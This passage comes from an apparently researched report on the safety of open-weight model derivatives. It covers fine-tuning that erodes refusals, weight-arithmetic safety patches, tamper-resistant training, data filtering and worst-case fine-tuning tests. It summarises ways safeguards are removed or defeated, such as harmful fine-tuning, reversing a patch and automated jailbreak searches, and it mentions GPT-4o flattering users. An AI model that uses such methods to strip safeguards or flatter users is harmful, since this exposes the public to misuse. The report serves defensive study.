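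The tool-calling version of Qwen improved on safety, but it also answered far fewer harmless requests than its parent, so it seems to have become less willing to answer in general. Vikhr-Instruct is a better example of a derivative that became safer, because it answered almost as many harmless requests as its parent.

Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that includes Meta's base model and the model with its refusals removed. Without those two, the average is 3.3. Two of the remaining models, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, were probably built from the base model, so they may have had no refusals to lose. Han and Takahashi found that their weights differed from those of Meta's instruction-following version by 18.3%, exactly as much as the base model's did, while no other Llama derivative differed by more than 3.8%. Both score higher on safety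 than the base model, so their fine-tuning may have added some safety. Without these two as well, the average loss for the four remaining derivatives is 0.6 points.

Small differences like this may be noise. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was acceptable, mostly by choosing between two labels, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of the answers. If they had chosen between two labels at random, all three would have agreed on about 25%. Taking a majority vote helps a little, and a separate AI judge mostly agreed with the majority on one of the main safety benchmarks, but a change of two or three points still means very little. All the models were also instructed to refuse unsafe requests. An ordinary user might not include that instruction, and it could hide some of the damage. That may be one reason even the Llama derivative whose refusals had been deliberately removed lost only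 1.9 points.

The results also cast doubt on judging a derivative's safety by inspecting its weights. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points even though its refusal direction was almost the same as its parent's (a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical). This fits the idea that a model can still recognise harmful requests without refusing them. The tool-calling Qwen model's behaviour changed greatly, even though its weights changed by only about 0.1% at the layer measured. Similar weights are good evidence that one model was derived from another, but they don't show that the two behave alike.

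Han and Takahashi mainly wanted to repair derivatives without retraining them. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the developer's version and took the difference between the average internal activations for the two sets as a safety direction. They made a small patch that strengthens this direction in the weights and added the same patch to every derivative in the family. In the Llama group, the average safety score rose from 50.9 to 59.3, above the 55.8 of Meta's own version. In the Qwen group, it rose from 64.7 to 68.2.

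The patch also raised the safety scores of the developers' own versions, which had lost no safety, so it seems to add caution rather than restore what fine-tuning took away. Averaged over safety, cyber misuse, harmless requests answered and general ability, the patch made up 2.3 of the 4.2 points that the Llama group had lost and 2.8 of the 7.7 that the Qwen group had lost. Three of the Llama derivatives, including Vikhr-Instruct, had a lower average with the patch than without it.

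We can't infer from the nine models how many derivatives on Hugging Face are less safe than their parents. Han and Takahashi chose them for variety and good documentation, and people who document their work carefully may also train more carefully. The models are also very small by current standards and come from only two families. Han and Takahashi also tested four derivatives each of an 8-billion-weight Llama and a 27-billion-weight Qwen, but about half of those were made to remove refusals or trained on harmful data.

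Results for medical models are similarly mixed. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) compared 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Each model controlled a simulated hospital robot and received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. Seven of the medical models obeyed fewer of these instructions than their counterparts did. On average, the share of instructions obeyed was 3.4 percentage points lower for the medical models, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.451).

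Whether the medical models were safer than their counterparts varied by model family. The UltraMedical models were safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights and safer at 27 billion. Many of these models had few refusals to lose in this setting, since the median open-weight model in the study broke medical ethics rules on 72.8% of the instructions. These results don't translate directly to chatbots, because a model that refuses a dangerous question in a chat may still carry out a dangerous command to a robot.

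### What is known past the first generation

There is little evidence on later generations. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey of risks, calls preserving safety across successive updates the central challenge for changes to a model's weights. In the most relevant experiments, a single team put one model through several rounds of fine-tuning.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in succession: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They used 5,000 examples for each task and merged each LoRA adapter into the model before training the next, much as three developers might if they fine-tuned the same model in turn. They tried all six possible task orders. Both models ended with a higher harmful-response rate than they started with, and much of the variation in that rate was associated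 with which task came last.

*SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reports a steeper decline. Models were fine-tuned on medicine, then law, then code, again with LoRA and 5,000 examples each. The safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat fell from 91.4 to 43.6, and that of a Mistral model from 88.7 to 39.2. Each score gives equal weight to refusals of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, so it is not a refusal rate. Losing all refusals would lower the score by at most 33.3 points, so Llama's drop of 47.8 must include a large decline in truthfulness, freedom from bias or both. The paper describes the damage as compounding, but the start and end scores can't show whether it built up evenly or came mostly from one step.

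Both experiments provide little evidence about public lineages, in which strangers build on one another's models. These developers use different methods and amounts of data, and some add their own safety examples. They also choose which derivative to build on, and may prefer models that are more capable or refuse less. IBM's Granite 3.2 kept nearly all of its parent's safety score, but IBM made both models and had a strong reason to check that the new one was still safe.

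### Why losses can't be multiplied across generations

A single fine-tune is, for several reasons, an unreliable basis for estimating the safety of later generations. In the LoRA run with 5,000 examples, the share of harmful requests that Llama responded to safely fell from 93.8% to 55.2%, so it kept about 59% of its safe responses. If every generation kept the same proportion, 35% of the original number would be left after two generations and 20% after three. Xu and colleagues' curve for use restrictions has the same percentages, but it is based on data from real lineages.

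Fine-tuning doesn't erode safety evenly. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, most of the drift towards danger happened early, but it lowered the safety score only from about 5.0 to 4.0. The score then fell below 1.0 even though the drift had slowed. This happened within one training run, but if successive fine-tunes drift in the same way, a first-generation model could pass a safety test when it is already close to a steep drop. Models derived from it might then lose most of their refusals after light training, and multiplying across generations would underestimate the loss.

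Multiplying the effects of successive fine-tunes could also be too pessimistic. When Guo and colleagues trained all of Llama's weights, 100 examples raised the harmful-response rate to 75.4%, and 5,000 examples left it at 71.2%, so fifty times as much data did no further damage. Refusals of different requests may also differ in strength. Suppose a model refuses 100 harmful requests, 50 firmly and 50 only just. The first fine-tune might remove the 50 weak refusals and the second might remove none, although multiplication would predict a further loss of 25.

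The order of the fine-tuning steps also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that the same three tasks left a model more or less safe depending on their order. If the safety losses from each task simply multiplied, the order would make no difference.

Someone who fine-tunes a derivative further can also restore refusals it has lost, as Guo and colleagues did in their experiments with ten safety examples. A few public derivatives are safer than their parents, with no sign that their makers were trying to repair safety. A third-generation model may therefore refuse more than its parent or refuse almost nothing, and the only way to find out is to test it.

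## Whether a safety fix can reach models already derived

Tests might show that many derivatives of a model no longer refuse harmful requests, or that all of them inherited a fault from the original. The original developer would then want to correct derivatives that other people have already made. Software maintainers face the same task when someone finds a security flaw in code that others have forked, and they respond by releasing patches.

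### How a security patch travels between forks

A patch lists the lines to remove from a program and the lines to add. Once an upstream maintainer has published a fix, a fork's maintainer can merge it along with all other upstream changes, copy only that fix, or rewrite it by hand if the two versions differ too much. In each case, the fork's maintainer has to hear about the fix and act on it.

*Mind the Gap* measured the delay in 3,820 actively maintained forks of popular GitHub projects. It tracked 33,767 changes from their creation until the last fork to adopt them had done so. The median time was about three days, but one in ten changes took more than 50 days. Waiting for forks to pull the change accounted for 72.9% of the time. These figures cover only changes that forks adopted. The researchers also reviewed 153 cases in which one repository had a security-related change that a related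 one seemed to lack, and judged that 83 of them left a known vulnerability unfixed.

On a much larger scale, *Did You Forkget It?* started from 7,162 repositories with known vulnerabilities and found 2.2 million forks that had inherited vulnerable code. The latest version of 1.7 million of these still seemed to lack a fix. That number overstates the danger, because only 1,364 of the 1.7 million had more than 100 stars and 10 forks of their own, and many of the rest are probably copies nobody uses. The automatic search also overlooks some fixes. When the researchers checked 195 cases in popular forks by hand, 135 lacked the fix. Most of the maintainers who replied to them admitted the problem but lacked the resources to solve it.

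In August 2025, the software company Edera found a flaw that shows how much work this can take. The flaw was in async-tar, a library for unpacking archive files, and could let an attacker run their own code on a victim's machine. Edera's *TARmageddon (CVE-2025-62518)* traces it through a chain of forks, from async-tar to tokio-tar, krata-tokio-tar and astral-tokio-tar. The most popular of the four, tokio-tar, had over 5 million downloads and appeared to be abandoned. An Edera employee told CyberScoop that people had forked the code repeatedly as the original project became unmaintained, and had copied the bug each time.

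Edera had patches within a day but needed 60 days of secrecy to contact each project separately. Neither async-tar nor tokio-tar listed a security contact, so Edera had to find the maintainers itself. Someone at tokio-tar replied on 22 August and received the patch, but the project was still unpatched when Edera disclosed the flaw on 21 October. Edera advised users to switch to astral-tokio-tar. It also warned the developers of several applications that relied on the code, but most never answered.

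Writing the fix was easier than getting it into forks, partly because patches stop fitting as forks diverge from the original. *Did You Forkget It?* excluded 43% of its shortlisted cases because the fork no longer contained all the files that the fix changed.

### Adding a fix to weights

A patch for weights can't replace a few faulty lines, because behaviour is spread over many numbers. The nearest equivalent uses subtraction. Someone takes a safer and a less safe version of the same model, subtracts one from the other, number by number, and adds the difference to the derivative:

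new weights = derivative weights + *k* × (safer weights − less safe weights)

The factor *k* sets the strength of the patch. Here is an example with a model of only three weights and *k* = 0.5:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer version | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Less safe version | 0.40 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| Difference | 0.10 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Derivative | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
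| Derivative + 0.5 × difference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

The derivative's maker started from the safer version and trained it for a new task. This moved the second weight from −0.20 to 0.30, and moved the other two halfway towards their less safe values. The patch restores those two and leaves the second unchanged, so the derivative regains its safety and keeps its new skill. With *k* = 1 the patch would overshoot, giving weights of 0.55, 0.30 and 0.70.

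Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, used this formula to repair versions of Llama 2. They made an unsafe copy of Meta's chat model by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions with unsafe answers, then subtracted the copy's weights from the original's. They used this difference rather than the one between the chat and base models because the latter also includes what made the chat model helpful. They then fine-tuned the chat model on five harmless datasets, covering code, maths and instructions in three languages, and added half of the difference to each resulting model. The average harmful-response rate fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for models fine-tuned on all their weights. *Safety Arithmetic* (2024) combined a similar correction to the weights with adjustments to the model's internal activity, and also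 found fewer harmful answers from models fine-tuned for maths and code.

These experiments restored refusals that the model once had. A developer that discovers a new fault would need to teach the model something new. It could train the released model a little further, subtract the released weights from the corrected ones and publish the difference. The arithmetic is the same as in the experiments, but success at restoring lost refusals is only weak evidence that a new correction would transfer as well.

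### Conditions and costs

The two models used to make the patch must have the same architecture as the derivative, so that each weight in the patch corresponds to one in the derivative. All three models must also share a common ancestor. If two developers separately train models with the same architecture, the thousandth weight in one has a different function from the thousandth weight in the other, so a patch calculated from one would only add noise to the other.

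The derivative also can't have drifted too far from the original model. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tested when the weight changes from fine-tuning one version of a model can be added to another. The method worked best when the two versions were close and linearly connected, which roughly means that a model on the straight line between their weights would still perform well.

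Within these limits, a weight patch has the advantage over a licence term or a model card that the maker of a third-generation derivative can add it directly, without waiting for the makers of the first two generations. This works because the derivative still consists of the original weights plus a series of changes. But the maker has to know which original model the derivative came from, and many model pages don't record it.

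The main drawback is that the patch can reduce the derivative's own skill. In the example, the third weight might have moved to 0.90 because the new task required it, in which case the patch would undo useful training. *LSSF* (2026) separates the difference between the safe and unsafe versions into a part that carries safety and a part that suppresses general ability, so adding the whole difference brings in both.

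In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) applied Bhardwaj and colleagues' method at increasing strengths to two derivatives, one trained on harmful data and one trained to summarise conversations. At the highest strength, the harmful model's share of safe answers rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the summarising model's score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. Bhardwaj and colleagues had reported that their repaired models kept most of their ability. The results are compatible because those models had lost some safety by accident, and a weak patch was enough to repair them.

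### Newer patches

*SafeGene* describes a patch that a developer could make once and reuse across a model's derivatives. The researchers weakened the safety of a copy of the model, then trained an adapter that made the copy respond like the safe original. They kept the adapter only in layers that reacted more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones. To repair a derivative, they added this adapter and used a few safety examples to adjust its strength in each layer.

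The patch lowered the average harmful-response rate for fine-tuned versions of five models from 39.91% to 28.44%, which was below the rate before fine-tuning. The rate fell by 21.5 points for a small Qwen model but only 4.4 for Llama-3-8B. Accuracy on the derivatives' tasks barely changed, from 90.06% to 90.12%. But those tasks included sorting news stories by topic and answering yes-or-no questions, where small changes to a model are less likely to lower accuracy. A patch could do more damage to a derivative that writes long answers.

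Both AI judges found fewer harmful answers after the patch, but their ratings differed so much that the absolute rates mean little. For one Qwen model, the main judge rated about 43% of answers harmful after fine-tuning and 32% after the patch. The second judge, given a sample of 2,400 answers each time, found 80 harmful ones after fine-tuning (3%) and 11 after the patch.

In a side experiment, the researchers skipped the adjustment for each derivative, and the harmful-response rate was only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher. This is the most useful result for open-weight models because it means the maker of a derivative could get most of the benefit by downloading a standard patch and adding it, with no safety data of their own.

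Li and colleagues trained their patch to avoid side effects. They fine-tuned a model on a mixture of harmful and ordinary data, and after each step they updated the patch so that it restored refusals without spoiling ordinary answers. The patch therefore had to keep working as fine-tuning made the model worse. They made one patch each for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B and tested it on models fine-tuned with other data. At least 94% of answers to harmful requests were safe in every test, and task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores.

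If these results hold up elsewhere, the trade-off between safety and skill is much less of an obstacle. But Li and colleagues designed the patch for companies that fine-tune models on customers' behalf, apply the patch themselves and never release the weights. They leave for future work both borderline requests and deliberate attempts to defeat the patch. Han and Takahashi tried a single patch per model family on derivatives published by third parties. The patches raised safety on average but left some models worse overall.

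*You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) also provides evidence against using one patch for everything. It compared adapters with safe versions of the same adapters and found that the corrections for different subject areas pointed in almost unrelated directions. This is probably because the adapters were made for base models with no refusal training, so they had no common behaviour for a patch to restore. Derivatives of a model that refuses all lose much the same behaviour, and one patch may restore it.

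### Who would install a safety patch

Even a patch with no side effects works only if users install it. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that users have less reason to install safety patches for models than for software. A software patch usually protects the person who installs it, but a safety patch for a model often removes something that person could do before. For instance, someone who uses an image generator to make nude art would lose that ability by updating, and may even prefer not to report a flaw. Malicious users have a reason to refuse every safety fix.

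Suppose users install a patch if the harm it spares them outweighs the effort of installing and testing it plus the value they place on whatever it removes. A software patch usually removes almost nothing they value. The argument is that users have less reason to install a model's safety patch, because it often spares them little harm and removes something they value.

Suppose a hospital answers staff questions with a medical derivative. *You Snooze, You Lose* describes how such users now download an adapter that someone else trained, on data they can't inspect, and merge it into a base model. If the model gives dangerous advice, patients may be hurt and the hospital may be liable, so *h* is large. The value of *r* is small but not zero, because a more cautious model might refuse a doctor's legitimate question about a fatal dose. Testing the patched model would also take work. The hospital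 would probably still want the patch, and Seger and colleagues' argument hardly applies to it. Its problems are more like those of tokio-tar's users, because the adapter's maker may have lost interest and the hospital may not hear that a fix exists.

Someone else may want a model with no refusals at all, perhaps to write fraudulent emails. The patch prevents no harm to this person and removes exactly what they want, so *h* is zero and *r* is large. Making the patch free and automatic would reduce *t*, which would help the hospital, but this person would still turn it off. They could even reverse the patch, subtracting the difference instead of adding it, to weaken refusals further. Han and Takahashi acknowledge that publishing such patches carries a risk of misuse, though the risk is probably small because refusals are already easy to remove.

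The argument is therefore right about the users who matter most for deliberate misuse, but too pessimistic about many others. The contrast with software is also less sharp than the argument implies. Some software flaws mainly hurt third parties, as when criminals take over a device and use it to attack someone else. And people often fail to install patches that would protect them, as Seger and colleagues point out. Many makers of derivatives have no strong feelings about refusals, so *h* and *r* are both small and the outcome depends on *t*. A patch would reach many of them if their tools applied it by default, but not if they had to find and test it themselves.

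### New base models as a substitute for patches

Since developers usually correct faults in the next model instead, a correction reaches a derivative only if someone rebuilds it on the new base.

Rebuilding can be laborious even when the new model looks almost the same. *Heirloom* (2026) studied phones that store a small personal adapter for each user. When the base model, Qwen3-4B, received an update that kept its architecture, copying the old adapters across lowered accuracy by 7.2 points and left 18 of 19 users worse off. The adapters no longer fitted because the update had changed the base weights and how the model encodes word positions. Reproducing the old personal model's behaviour on stored inputs worked much better. Accuracy was only 0.8 points below the old model's, a difference that could be due to chance. This shortcut is attractive for anyone who has kept their inputs, but a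 new model that learns to imitate an old one may also learn the fault that prompted the move.

*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) presents a way to move fine-tuning to a new version of a model without retraining or extra data, though it leaves versions with different numbers of layers to future work. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* includes the reverse, "backporting", which adds the changes from fine-tuning a newer version to an older one. A developer might use this to give an old model the safety training of its successor. The experiments on when transfer works used maths training, so it is unclear whether refusals would transfer equally well.

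The evidence on how quickly derivatives move to newer base models is indirect. Online communities soon turn to new releases, but people still download old models such as Llama 3.1 8B in large numbers. Enthusiasts probably get the corrections quickly, while an organisation that has built and tested a product on an old model may stay with it for years. Download counts can't settle this, because they don't show whether a new derivative has replaced an old one.

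Moving to a newer base also doesn't guarantee a safer model. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) tested the instruction-following versions of four successive releases of Google's Gemma. An automated search, run three times on each model, combined tricks such as role-play and coded text to find many different attacks. An attack counted as a success if an AI judge decided the model had not refused and its answer was harmful. Mitra also sent each model 400 harmful requests without the search. The last three columns of the table show results from the search.

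| Model | Success without the search | Success overall | Cybercrime | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 (7B) | 5.2% | 21.3% | 70.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 5.2% | 19.0% | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 11.3% | 33.7% | 83.3% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 4.6% | 12.3% | 1.9% | 52.8% |

Someone who promptly moved a derivative from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 would have started from a less safe model. Waiting for Gemma 4 would have given them a safer model overall, but one that was easier to trick into producing misinformation. With three runs per model, no difference between two models could reach the usual standard of statistical significance. But every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, and Gemma 3 was also the least safe when requests were sent without the search. The judge's labels are weaker evidence, because a larger AI model that checked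 46 answers the judge had labelled harmful agreed on only 34.

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 may have become less safe because it was the first Gemma that could process images, which required large changes to the architecture. Changes to the training data or methods could also explain it.

Mitra also replayed all the attacks from each generation on the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% succeeded, compared with 12.3% to 33.7% on the model that the search had targeted. Moving to a new base therefore seems to protect a derivative from most of the attacks that worked on the old one. This is probably not because Google fixed those particular weaknesses, since attacks designed for newer models mostly failed on older ones too. Gemma 4, the safest of the four in these tests, is also the first that Google released without use restrictions, so a maker who moves to it gains stronger refusals and is no longer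 bound by Google's licence terms.

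## What developers can build in or hold back before release

The original developer can change anything about a model before release, and every derivative will start from the result. After release, it can only publish new material, which others are free to ignore. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) surveys 16 unsolved problems that follow from this and illustrates the loss of control with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. It has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

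A developer can at least stop offering a model for download. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists this as an option because it can slow the model's spread. But withdrawing a model can't undo the spread that has already happened. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material and kept circulating after it was withdrawn.

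Suppose a developer wants nobody to use its model to make a biological weapon. It can train the model to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens. It can also try to make those refusals survive later fine-tuning. Or it can leave the relevant texts out of the training data, so that the model doesn't know the answers. Most developers rely on refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning can weaken by accident and which people can deliberately remove at little cost. Filters that run alongside the model don't solve this, because anyone with the weights can switch them off.

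### Making refusals harder to remove

Ordinary safety training is only concerned with how the model behaves at release. Tamper-resistant training also considers how it would behave after an attack. In one common version, the developer repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy briefly on harmful examples and checks how much its refusals have weakened. It then adjusts the original so that the next copy will hold out better. The developer tries to minimise this quantity:

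total loss = loss of the model itself + λ × loss of the attacked copy

The first loss is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers ordinary ones well. The second is low when the attacked copy still refuses harmful requests. The developer uses λ to set how much the second loss counts. Some methods instead try to ensure that training the model for harm also destroys its general ability.

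Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) complain in *TamperBench* that researchers test such defences in too many different ways for anyone to compare them. They cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers found that the best defences withstand only several hundred.

They therefore tested 21 models with up to about 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had specially hardened. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, ignoring any where the model lost more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. This matters because a broken model that agrees to everything is little use to a criminal. They scored answers from 0 to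 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully with harmful requests and were more specific and convincing. The most harmful score was above 0.74 for every model, including the hardened ones.

These are the worst results from about 360 attempts per model, so a typical attempt would do less damage. But a determined attacker can also try many settings and keep the most damaging result, so the worst result is the right measure of a defence against them.

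Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for these failures in *A Few Steps Further*, a survey of 15 defences. They found that each defence relies on a limited picture of the attacker, such as a short simulated attack or a small change to the weights. The developer has to commit to this picture before release, and the attacker can then train the finished model for as long as they choose. If the developer prepares for a longer attack, the attacker can train for longer still.

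To test this, they applied six of the defences to four models and trained each defended model on harmful examples at three settings. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1, at the most aggressive setting, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of an undefended model's.

The exceptions were one defence that kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some runs that made the model more harmful only by reducing its general ability, which is the purpose of the self-destructing defences. So the defences do hinder attackers. Casper and colleagues think they can do no more than that, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards.

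Making safeguards harder to remove deters individual users more than it protects a lineage of derivative models. If it takes a specialist a week to remove a model's refusals, most people won't do it themselves, but the specialist can publish the modified model and everyone else can download it.

Tamper resistance could help more when people fine-tune a model without meaning to remove its safeguards. A defence that fails after several hundred steps of hostile training might still survive a short, harmless fine-tune, such as the roughly 25 updates in Guo and colleagues' experiment. A defence built against harmful data may not also protect against harmless data, but preventing accidental damage seems a more realistic goal than stopping a determined attacker.

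### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned the dangerous material, an attacker has to teach it that material rather than just remove its refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a safeguard last longer. They tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon, and measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on related but harmless material.

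A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to use little computing power on each one. O'Brien and colleagues first used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. They then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept without further checks. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, determined which of the rest to remove. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

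O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One used the unfiltered data and the others used filtered versions. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed everything that the text search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. Many of those documents must have been harmless, but the researchers found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

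The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times more than models protected by the best existing defences that developers add after the original training.

For a well-funded group, 300 million tokens isn't much, about 0.05% of the models' original training data. But the group would need to find suitable texts and know which ones were accurate, whereas someone removing a model's refusals needs only a few examples, because the model already contains the relevant knowledge.

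Filtering also suits long chains of derivatives, because later developers don't have to do anything to keep the filtered knowledge out. Fine-tuning the model to schedule jobs in a workshop won't restore the missing virology, though fine-tuning it on medical papers might restore some of it. Legitimate users lose the knowledge too. A vaccine laboratory, for example, would probably find the model less useful and would have to add the virology itself.

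#### Where filtering falls short

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it was supplied in the prompt or they could look it up with a search tool. This is a serious limitation because people now routinely connect models to search engines. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its internal processing of harmful material, helped. But none of the defences they tried, alone or together, withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied information.

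The models were also small and deliberately undertrained. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when the unfiltered model answered 50% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. A larger model may learn more from the few relevant documents that the filter misses, and Casper and colleagues say it's unclear whether such models will need stricter filtering.

OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered the training data for hazardous biology and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way. The two did about equally well on biology. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because halving a dataset is very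 different from removing nearly everything on a subject. Textbooks and papers repeat one another, so half of them probably contain most of the facts.

Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other work that filtering can keep a model ignorant of a whole technical field, but it works less well for narrow scientific topics and for general tendencies such as writing toxic text. Abusive text takes no specialised knowledge to write. Neither do fraudulent emails, so no filter could stop a model that can write a polite business letter from writing them.

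Hacking is a harder case, but two Chinese developers have recently tried to filter it out. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the text and the practice exercises used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026), Tencent released its open model Hy4 eleven days later, having limited the model's cybersecurity training data to defensive content.

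Moonshot had a good reason not to depend on refusals. British and American government testers found that refusals didn't stop its earlier model, Kimi K3, from trying to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. NIST, the American standards agency, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3 was therefore limited more by its ability than by its safeguards.

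Filtering probably won't work as well for hacking as for biology. A programmer who understands how software fails can often work out how to attack it, and the same is probably true of a model. Defensive material also describes the weaknesses that attackers use. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between useful and harmful skills as an open question.

### Testing the worst case before release

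Whatever a developer builds in, it still has to decide whether the model is safe enough to publish. Testing only the finished model isn't enough, because other people will modify it. OpenAI therefore made and tested the most dangerous derivative it could before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialised data and had millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They then simulated such an attack using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed nearly all the model's refusals, with little effect on its general ability, and trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology version also learned to use a web browser better.

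OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that one of the two questions this work was meant to answer was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level OpenAI calls "High". In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals. OpenAI had judged o3, a closed model of its own, to be below High. On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. It was about equal to o3 on tests run by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, and weaker at hacking. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

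Wallace and colleagues also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open models much more capable in biology. On most tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss did before the harmful training. After that training, gpt-oss generally scored highest. For instance, it beat DeepSeek's R1 with a browser by 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capabilities available in open models. The comparison probably overstates the difference, because they gave only gpt-oss the harmful training, and DeepSeek's model might have improved just as much from it.

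#### How long the bound holds

The test supports a limited claim:

best result from the methods OpenAI tried ≤ best result any method could achieve

OpenAI measured how dangerous its open-weight model became when its own staff fine-tuned it for harm, and used the result to estimate what attackers could achieve. Treating the two as roughly equal was reasonable in August 2025, since few attackers had better training methods than OpenAI. The tests were imperfect, because most of them measured related skills rather than the ability to make a weapon. Still, their results are much better evidence than a refusal rate, which can drop to almost nothing after release.

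The bound weakens with time because the weights stay the same while the resources available to attackers improve. A later attacker may connect the model to tools that didn't exist when OpenAI tested it, or train it with better methods or data. For example, someone could fine-tune gpt-oss today on the answers of a model far stronger than any that existed in 2025. An attacker's budget of a few million dollars also buys more training each year.

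The same progress also gives attackers better models to start from, which is one reason not to worry too much. Someone planning a cyberattack now has little reason to spend millions improving gpt-oss when a newer open model is already more capable. An old model's bound therefore matters most if newer models are harder to misuse, for instance because their developers filtered the training data, or if developers stop publishing strong models.

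### Deciding whether and how to release

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute think the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risk are filtering the training data and testing the model with full access to its weights, including through worst-case fine-tuning. Tests only produce evidence, so developers also need a rule for acting on the results.

OpenAI gave much weight to what gpt-oss would add to the models people could already download. This is sensible for a single release, since a model that adds nothing does no new harm, but it can miss risk that builds up over many releases. Suppose each new model is 5% better at some dangerous task than the best existing open model, and every developer considers 5% negligible. After 15 releases, the best open model is about twice as good at that task.

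Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released its Inkling models, partly addresses this. The company says that staying within the existing frontier of dangerous capability is important but not sufficient. It also asked whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, for example by being easy to customise and able to handle images and sound. It ran its own safety tests, gave four outside organisations early access and did a fine-tuning study to find the worst case. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This is still a comparison with models already available, though a broader one than most.

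#### Releasing in stages

For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access gradually and choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. A developer might first offer the model through a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's own servers, and publish the weights only if these stages go well. It might also give vetted security teams early access so they can find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same model.

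During the hosted fine-tuning stage, customers can adapt the model, but the derivatives stay on the developer's machines. The developer can therefore test each one, repair it or shut it down. Licences and patches don't provide this kind of control, and the developer loses it when it publishes the weights.

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't give the developer complete control either. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) points out that researchers have also broken the safeguards of a closed OpenAI model by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than $0.20. If the developer notices a customer doing this, it can close the account.

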